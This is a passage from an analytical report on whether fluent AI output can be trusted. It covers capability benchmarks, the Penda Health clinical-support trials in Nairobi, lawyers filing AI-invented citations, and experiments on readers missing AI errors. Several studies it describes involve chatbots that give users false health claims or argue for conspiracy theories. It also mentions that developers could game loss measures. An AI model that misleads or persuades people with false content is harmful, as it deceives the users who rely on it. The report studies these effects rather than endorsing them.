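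A success rate of one half is also far too low for a discharge letter. Suppose the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is a fifth of its 50% horizon. On the curve above, a 27-hour horizon then shrinks to 5.4 hours at 80% and to about eight minutes at 99%. The 99% figure is only a rough guide because it relies on extrapolating the curve a long way, but it explains how a model that can do three days of programming may still be unsafe to use unsupervised for a short letter.

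The choice of tasks also matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can train models against those checks. METR also tried tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

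In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap partly reflects how Naam extrapolated, but it is so large that a hospital shouldn't read a horizon as the length of job it can hand over to an AI system.

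Defenders can reply that ability has risen on broader measures too. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose from about 145 in March 2025 to about 159 a year later. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Legal AI products have also outscored lawyers on several tasks in comparisons by the testing company Vals AI.

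### Whether skill with language tracks ability

There is also a more ambitious reply, which goes to the heart of the dispute about fluency. It holds that skill with language, properly measured, does track ability in general. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The tester takes text that the model never saw in training and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token given a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum and one given a 1% chance adds 4.61, so a lower sum is better.

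Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. When the next token is hard to guess, as in the last line of a calculation or the fix for a bug, a model can't give the right one a high probability unless it has in some sense worked out the answer.

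OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

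Loss and ability could have improved together without being related, because almost everything about AI has improved since 2022. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, separated the effect of loss from that of release date, using 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Together, loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. But among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. So loss is a good guide to ability, but much of the recent progress has come from something other than lower loss.

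Much of the systems' ability came from later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's falling loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave honestly. He also thinks developers could game loss. Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. Pachocki and Kaplan were debating how to set limits on AI development, not advising hospitals to rely on loss.

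The link between loss and capability has also weakened recently, as loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026 while two broad capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a long output to work towards an answer. Loss would not capture that difference, because it measures prediction one token at a time.

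None of this justifies judging a system by its prose. Loss is measured on text that somebody else wrote, so the tester can check the model's predictions against the words that came next. A reader who admires a model's letter is looking at text the model wrote itself, and has no such text to compare it with. Loss also penalises a model for giving a true detail a low probability, and a reader cannot tell from a smooth sentence whether the model has done so.

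Two models can differ greatly in loss while producing almost equally polished text. Suppose that nine tokens in ten depend on grammar and genre, and that both models predict these well, with an average loss of 0.1. The tenth carries a fact, such as the colour of a shirt. On such tokens, the weaker model has an average loss of 3.0 and the stronger one 2.0.

- Weaker model: L = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.39
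- Stronger model: L = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.29

Both models write equally good English, and all of the difference comes from the facts. The typical probability of the right fact rises from 5% to 14%, which is a real improvement, but both models would usually name the wrong colour.

Polished writing used to be stronger evidence of a capable system. If weak systems write a coherent page 60% of the time and strong ones 99%, a coherent page multiplies the odds that its author is a strong system by 1.65. If weak systems improve to 98%, the multiplier falls to 1.01. Language models have gone through roughly this change since 2019, when many of them became incoherent within a few paragraphs. The systems a buyer compares in 2026 have all been able to write coherent pages reliably for some time.

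### The people who do the work now

The strongest part of this view is its demand for a fair comparison. A tool with a 5% error rate is an improvement if staff make errors in 10% of cases, even though 5% sounds alarming on its own.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors a set of written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many people took this to mean that the model was better than the doctors and that the doctors had failed to make good use of it. In a 2025 follow-up on treatment decisions with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about the same as the model alone, so doctors can evidently benefit from using the model.

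The widest reported gap between AI and doctors comes from Microsoft. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and required both the AI system and the doctors to ask for each piece of information. The system diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, and experienced doctors diagnosed 20%. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so the 20% does not show how well doctors would diagnose these cases in a hospital.

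Written cases also include facts that a doctor would have to get from a frightened or confused patient. The best evidence about real consultations comes from Kenya.

### Two studies of one tool in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. In 2025 Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records. Whenever a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends a language model the notes so far and a summary of local guidelines. The clinician then sees a green tick, a yellow advisory or a red alert. They have to acknowledge a red alert before going on, but they still make every decision.

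Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues then had 108 doctors rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without telling them that the study involved an AI tool. The table covers the main period, March and April 2025. Its error rates were calculated from the relative reductions and numbers needed to treat that Korom and colleagues report.

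| Type of error | Visits with an error, no tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The first column of figures matters as much as the last because, if the raters were right, more than half of ordinary visits included a meaningful treatment error. A tool could be far from perfect and still improve on that.

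The study by Korom and colleagues was not an independent evaluation. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which supplied the model, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. Most of the other authors worked for Penda, which had built the tool. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these interests could have biased the result, and the paper also reports a disappointing finding. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, which is not a significant difference.

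The raters saw only the notes, so they couldn't tell whether a clinician hadn't asked a question or just hadn't written it down. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes ran to about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The raters also didn't agree with each other very well.

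A second team soon ran a stricter test of the same tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Three of the authors were from Penda and none were from OpenAI, and the Gates Foundation funded the study. The main measure, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

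The notes improved again, and clinicians with the tool had 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues detected no improvement in antibiotic use or in the care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The university adds that hospitalisation and death are so rare in primary care that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them.

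One result suggests that the clinics could have benefited more from the tool than they did. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red-alert messages and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in fewer than 20% of these cases and not at all in 23%.

### What waiting costs

One death in the first study is very direct evidence that withholding a tool can cause harm. A young adult came to a Penda clinic with chest pain and a racing heart and saw a clinician in the group without AI Consult. The software was running in the background so that researchers could compare the groups. It produced several red alerts calling for a closer check of the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them, and the patient died. Korom and colleagues judged that the alerts might have prevented the lapse.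 An infant with low oxygen also died in the AI group. The tool had recommended oxygen, but the clinician may never have seen the alerts because of early technical faults.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with making her act on it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Individual cases like this can't establish how often the tool helps, just as the New Mexico brief can't establish how often ChatGPT invents witnesses.

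The argument needs a calculation. Suppose that a tool has probability p of being good, in which case it prevents B serious errors a month, and that otherwise it causes H. Using it during a review of T months changes the expected number of errors prevented by

T × [pB − (1 − p)H]

This is positive whenever p is greater than H/(B + H). If a bad tool would do as much harm as a good one prevents, the clinic should start once the tool is more likely than not to help. If a bad tool would do nine times as much harm, the clinic should be more than 90% sure that the tool will help before it starts.

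The Kenyan trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If they all resembled the visits in the trial, the best estimate would mean 2,000 fewer failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The model costs about four cents a patient. A clinic that waited for statistical significance before using the tool would be giving a lot of weight to the possibility of 400 more failures.

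This seems right for Penda, but it applies less well to many other buyers. B is large at Penda because the clinics are busy and the staff have limited training. A teaching hospital with specialists on site has less to gain. H is small because AI Consult only comments on what a clinician has already written, whereas a tool that writes the record itself can enter the wrong drug. The formula also counts harm only during the review. If nobody is measuring, a bad tool stays in use after T months and keeps causing errors, so the case for starting early depends on someone being able to notice the errors and stop using the tool.

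### Learning from use, and the reply

Penda's experience supports the claim that people learn things from using a tool that they can't learn from reviewing it. In the first month the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda's staff then watched clinicians at work and found that replies were too slow when many people used the system at once. They fixed the code, coached clinicians, and told each one how often they left a red alert unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors reached 13%. The underlying model, GPT-4o, was the same throughout, so testing it on written cases would not have revealed any of this.

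Reviews also go out of date. Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. By then the model they had tested was several generations old. A hospital that waits for published trials will always be reading about an older product than the one on sale.

But Penda did test its system. Before the rollout, its quality team audited 100 random cases from an earlier version and found no harmful advice, and its clinicians and engineers tried to make the new version fail. It kept half of its clinicians as a comparison group and let outside researchers run a trial. METR's horizons, Epoch AI's index, the scores on written cases and pretraining loss are test results too. People who say that the systems have shown their ability are relying on measurements, which is what the other side asks for.

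So the two sides disagree about who should test, how much and when. The Kenyan studies suggest that it matters who does the testing. The study with OpenAI's involvement counted errors in the notes and projected 22,000 fewer diagnostic errors a year at Penda. The later team made patients' health its main measure and found no clear change. Giving a tool to half of the staff and comparing the results, as Penda did, seems better than waiting a year, at least where a clinician makes every decision and the tool can be switched off.

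The amount of testing a buyer needs depends on how rare a failure it must rule out. When a sample of n cases contains no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Penda's audit found no harmful advice in the 99 of 100 cases that had enough documentation to assess, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, a clinic would need about 3,000 cases with no harmful output. Penda sees that many patients in three days, but a qualified person would have to read the notes.

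## The view that the checking professional is safeguard enough

A separate test before adoption can look unnecessary if a qualified person has to read the output anyway. On this view, the tool doesn't have to be reliable, because a lawyer, doctor or official checks what it produces, signs it and answers for any mistake, as she would for a trainee's work. Courts and professional regulators mostly reason this way. Vendors often do too, in contract terms that make the customer responsible for checking output before using it.

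The leading English authority is the Divisional Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases where lawyers had put false citations before a court. The Divisional Court held that a lawyer who uses AI for research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee or an internet search. It also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to make sure everyone working under them understands this. The ruling is based on rules older than language models. The solicitors' code of conduct forbids misleading a court and makes solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, added guidance on AI on 18 May 2026, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability*.

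American courts have taken a similar view. According to a news report republished by TheNigeriaLawyer, the Fifth Circuit (the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) considered a special rule on AI but decided in 2024 that the existing rules for lawyers were enough. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the court fined a lawyer $2,500 because she had not verified a brief drafted with AI and was not forthcoming when the judges asked about it. Other judges wanted more explicit rules. An industry source in TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI* says that more than 300 federal judges now have orders or local rules on AI in filings.

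Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the main list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the delay did not change the oversight duty.

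The Act supports this view less than it first appears to, because it also requires risk management, data governance and an appropriate level of accuracy. The legislators evidently didn't think a human checker made those unnecessary.

### Why a check might be enough

One advantage of relying on the checker is clear responsibility. If a brief cites an invented case, the court can fine the lawyer who signed it, and her client can sue her. She could also lose her licence, so she has a stronger reason to find the error than a vendor whose contract disclaims liability for it.

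Unlike a test, a check also applies to the letter that is about to go out, so a careful reader has a chance of catching a mistake that no earlier test covered. For people who want testing first, the only comparable answer to uneven ability is to test again.

Professionals can also start checking AI output without waiting for a regulator. The European Commission asked two standards bodies to produce technical standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. A hospital that held off until the standards were complete would still be waiting, but its doctors could have been checking letters during that time.

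Lastly, checking may be quick. Many legal products link each statement to its source. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit that runs a public database of court decisions, offers a free tool that opens the case a citation refers to. A version for developers compares every citation in a brief with the more than 18 million in the project's records. Exposing a fake case would once have taken a trip to the library, but can now be done in seconds.

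Courts are a good place to test this view because lawyers already have a duty to verify their work, judges punish breaches of that duty, and many of the failures appear in published decisions.

### From one fake brief to 2,334 cases

The first famous failure was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that the case existed. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how appeals courts now quote that line to other lawyers.

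Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has collected such cases since April 2025. His database held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly numbers for 2026 have been falling.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases logged |
| --- | --- |
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
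| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin investigated whether hallucinations were a problem for the courts and concluded that they are not a major one. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

Matthew Lee, an English barrister who keeps a separate British list, is more worried. He writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) that he wrongly expected the technology to have solved the problem by now. He knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had 100 entries by October 2026, though some are only suspected uses of AI.

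### What the count leaves out

Neither list can say how often a professional's check fails. Let N be the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI, e the share of drafts that contain an invented case or a similar error, m the share of those errors that the lawyer misses, and d the share of missed errors that somebody else catches and a court writes about. The number of documented cases is then

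D = N × e × m × d

Whether a checking professional is safeguard enough depends on the share of AI errors the professional misses. Charlotin's count of court cases involving AI hallucinations does not measure that share. The risk to a client depends on the same share multiplied by the rate at which the AI makes errors.

Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented cases of AI hallucinations with the roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023 in its report *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026). That is a rate of one in 42,000, but most of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI-drafted brief, and many involved no brief at all. The 955 also includes only errors that someone noticed. The true rate among AI-assisted briefs must therefore be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

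The decline is hard to interpret for the same reason. The count fell by 19% from the first quarter to the third. If courts had documented 40% of the missed errors in the first quarter and 33% in the third, that alone would explain the fall, even if neither the models nor the lawyers had improved. But N has probably grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings rose by half between the two quarters and detection stayed the same, the rate of uncaught errors per filing fell by almost half, which would support Charlotin's explanation. The last quarter is the least informative, because it was a little over half finished and some of its decisions may reach the database late.

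Both lists are also hard to use for judging professionals, because most of the people in them aren't lawyers. Hicks says that more than 800 of Charlotin's cases involve licensed lawyers. In Lee's list, 64% of entries involve people representing themselves, 18% involve lawyers or law firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Someone who represents herself has no qualified person checking the draft, so her case is no evidence of how well such checks work. If anything, the large share of self-represented people suggests that people without a checker get into trouble more often, but Lee warns that his figures don't establish comparative rates. He is right, because nobody knows how many people in each group use AI.

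### Three lawyers and a rule that did not exist

The High Court case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) shows how a professional's check can go wrong. An insolvency practitioner was changing firms, and the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the court to transfer his cases to colleagues and release him from liability. The judge wanted to know what power he had to release a liquidator. A junior associate put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting, and later asked it for the exact words of rule 12.37(5). The program produced a paragraph in the style of an insolvency rule that gave the court this power. The real rule 12.37(5) deals with who may apply.

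The reply also advised the associate to verify the wording on the government's legislation website before relying on it. The associate apparently never did, and emailed the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power without success, and assumed that her junior had found something she had missed. The supervising partner assumed the quotation was genuine and replied that the documents looked "good to go". The senior associate gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it. Soon afterwards the program again recommended checking the wording, but the letter still went out.

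The judge caught the error because he knew that part of the rules and was surprised by a power he had never noticed. When he asked for an explanation, the junior associate used the program to draft that too, and the second letter presented the invented text as only a summary. The judge publicly admonished the firm and the two senior lawyers, and Pinsent Masons referred the matter to the solicitors' regulator. He remarked that anyone reading the program's messages would think an intelligent human had written them, and that they were often plainly wrong.

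Three qualified people had the letter, and any of them could have looked up the rule in a few minutes. The firm's policy required staff to fact-check everything. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of errors get past all of them. If the second and third rely on the first, close to 20% get past. Having more people sign off on a document therefore may not make it much safer.

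The case also bears on whether a model can protect users by admitting uncertainty. This model admitted it more than once, and in the right place, but the warnings stayed in the chat window. The two people with the most experience saw only the confident paragraph.

A defender of the checking view can reply that nobody in this story checked anything, so it is evidence about negligence, not about checking. That's correct, and it applies to most of the cases in both databases. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* describes an immigration case, *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), in which a solicitor said that a part-time trainee had drafted the document and not verified the references. The tribunal rejected that excuse, and lawyers must now sign a statement on the judicial review claim form that the authorities they cite exist. But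 an organisation that relies on checking is protected only by the checks its busy staff carry out. If they skip one check in ten, 10% of errors get through even if they catch every error they look for.

### Prosecutors and the errors nobody was looking for

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, has had two such failures before the High Court this year. In an extradition appeal, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, its lawyers relied on two cases that don't exist. The cases first appeared in a CPS document of 3 June 2025. A barrister repeated them in a document of 12 June, and the court did not notice the error when it considered whether to allow the appeal. The error came to light only in February 2026, when the barrister and then the other side's lawyers could not find the cases in legal databases.

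The CPS accepted that AI was the likely source but blamed the lawyer who had not checked the document. Managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer, found no similar problem, judged the work good and concluded that the risk of a recurrence was low. By the 3/n rule, finding no problem in 78 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The review also suggests that a generally careful lawyer can let through a serious error.

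A second fictitious case surfaced in October. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that a senior Crown prosecutor compiled the written record of a decision to continue prosecuting a child. The record cited a 2024 authority called *R v J* three times, but no such case exists. She said she had meant a House of Lords decision called *R v JTB*. The judges found her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because the legal principles in the record were sound. They did not say how the citation got there, so this may not be an AI error.

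The *R v J* record is relevant even if no AI was involved, because the false citation in this internal document came out through a legal challenge by the child's side. Most decisions by officials, doctors and managers never face such a challenge. The judge in the Pinsent Masons case made a related point about uncontested applications, where no opposing party can notice a mistake. In court, a checked document normally gets two more readers, the judge and an opponent who is looking for errors. This scrutiny catches judges' mistakes too. TechNewsWorld's source describes two federal judges whose AI-assisted opinions were withdrawn after lawyers flagged invented citations. A hospital discharge letter has no opponent to check it, so court cases probably make professional checking look like a better safeguard than it is.

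American prosecutors have made the same mistake. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court publicly reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a former government lawyer, for a brief with fabricated quotations. He had drafted it with AI and had not verified it.

### Errors that a quick check misses

Discussing *Mata* in his *ABA Journal* column, the legal writer Bryan Garner observes that fabricated cases are the easiest errors to catch. If models now invent fewer of them, the remaining errors may be harder to see. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law, a passage Calvert (2026) cites in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. A November *Texas Lawyer* headline likewise suggested that subtler errors might be replacing fake citations.

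Hicks matches each kind of mistake with the check that catches it. The right-hand column is a rough judgment of the effort involved.

| Mistake | What catches it | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case doesn't exist | A citation lookup | Seconds |
| A court has since overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks later rulings | A minute or two, usually with a subscription |
| The case doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case | Minutes to hours |
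| The brief gives away a point or drops a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Much of the work of writing the brief |

Linked sources help most with the error in the first row, which seems to be becoming rarer. A link to a real case may make the third kind of error more persuasive. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass a citator search and may survive a quick skim, because it comes from a related area of law. Looking up a case has also become a little less simple, since a search for an invented case can turn up the ruling that condemned it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new notice on the research service Lexis that marks decisions containing unverifiable citations.

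There is evidence that fake citations are becoming less common, but it covers only the errors that courts can most easily find. If the software leaves out a strong argument that was in an earlier filing, a judge who reads the weaker one has no reason to suspect the omission, and no database will record it.

### What a check costs

The time spent checking also decides whether the tool is worth using. Suppose that a lawyer who charges $300 an hour has a task that takes 120 minutes by hand. With the tool she spends 10 minutes writing the request and 60 minutes checking the draft, so she saves 50 minutes, worth $250. Suppose also that a serious error that gets past her costs $20,000 in sanctions, lost fees and harm to the client. If p is the chance of such an error per task, the average gain is

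$250 − p × $20,000

If she misses an error in 1% of tasks, she gains an average of $50 per task, but at 2% she loses $150. The break-even rate is 1.25%, or one missed error in 80 tasks. At that rate, a lawyer who does one such task a week would need more than a year and a half, on average, to see a single missed error.

This assumes that she never makes a $20,000 error working alone. If she makes one 1% of the time, a 2% miss rate with the tool raises her error rate by only one percentage point, and she gains $50 again.

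The chance of a missed error depends on how often the draft contains one and how often the professional catches it. In the table below, longer checks catch more errors but reduce the time saved. The catch rates are invented for illustration, though trials with professionals have measured real ones.

| Minutes spent checking | Value of time saved | Errors caught | Net gain if 5% of drafts have a serious error | Net gain if 1% do |
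| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $550 | 0% | −$450 | $350 |
| 30 | $400 | 50% | −$100 | $300 |
| 60 | $250 | 80% | $50 | $210 |
| 90 | $100 | 90% | $0 | $80 |

The less reliable tool is worthwhile only with the hour-long check, and then only barely, while the better tool is worthwhile under every option. The tool's error rate therefore matters more to the result than anything the lawyer does, which is a problem for the claim that a tool need not be reliable. She also needs the error rate to decide how long to spend checking, but she can't get it from her own few dozen tasks, so somebody has to measure it.

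In the last column, where only 1% of drafts contain a serious error, the most profitable choice is not to check at all. Better tools may therefore lead to less checking as well as fewer errors.

Sanctions are supposed to prevent this, but they have to be large. With the 5% tool, skipping the check saves the lawyer another $300 of time and adds $800 of expected harm, much of which may fall on her client. Skipping pays if she expects to bear less than $7,500, or three eighths, of the cost of an error. If she thinks an error has an even chance of going unnoticed, the penalty for one that is caught would have to be $15,000. The lawyer in *Fletcher* paid $2,500 and Aarons paid $5,000 in New Mexico. A judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.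 On these numbers, the fines are too small to make lawyers check, and most of the deterrence has to come from fear of public embarrassment and of losing the right to practise.

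## Whether readers and trained professionals notice fluent errors

Researchers have measured how many errors readers catch by giving people AI output they knew to be right or wrong. In some experiments, participants only rated how likely each answer was to be correct, which tests whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. In others, participants answered the question themselves, and the researchers recorded whether they followed bad advice. The largest experiments recruited members of the public, and those closest to high-stakes work recruited doctors.

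### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recruited 301 Americans for two experiments. In the first, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers also extracted the probability the model assigned to each answer, which ordinary users never see. For both the human and model estimates, they calculated an AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one.

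| Model and questions | Readers' AUC | AUC of the model's own probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the readers learned very little from the explanations. These readers would score about 0.4 on the Fluency Fallacy index of Taillandier and colleagues.

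Signal detection theory offers a way to turn an AUC into a rough catch rate. Suppose that readers' confidence in right answers and in wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, with peaks d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.59 gives d = 0.32. A reader who accepts 90% of the right answers will then accept Φ(1.28 − 0.32) ≈ 83% of the wrong ones, so she catches about one error in six. If she could see the model's own probabilities, with an AUC of 0.75, she would catch 37%. These are rates for reading alone, without looking anything up.

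The participants knew little about the subjects, and experts should do better. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer they were right less often (33%) than the model (39%). The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers used to a more accurate chatbot would naturally overestimate these models, so the participants' overestimates are weaker evidence than their failure to tell which answers were wrong.

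In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. But their AUC, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the third version, so the extra reasoning made both right and wrong answers seem more believable.

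A friendly manner has a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the chatbot more credible when it replied more conversationally.

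In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. People rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction undid the effect of arguing for it.

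### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A professional who is unsure can look something up, ask a colleague or leave the question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to leave a question open. They asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. The table shows the results when right or wrong answers had no consequences for participants.

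| Experiment | People | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The participant counts in the last three rows also include people who played for money. In the second experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it. In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, and people followed it just as readily as when they had to ask for it.

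People with AI gave fewer correct answers than people without it, so some must have dropped an answer they knew or could have guessed. The experiment is better evidence that people can't recognise an unreliable answer than that they are irrational to accept it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't be sensible delegation because its advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the same questions correctly, so someone who had used a good chatbot before had a reason to trust this one.

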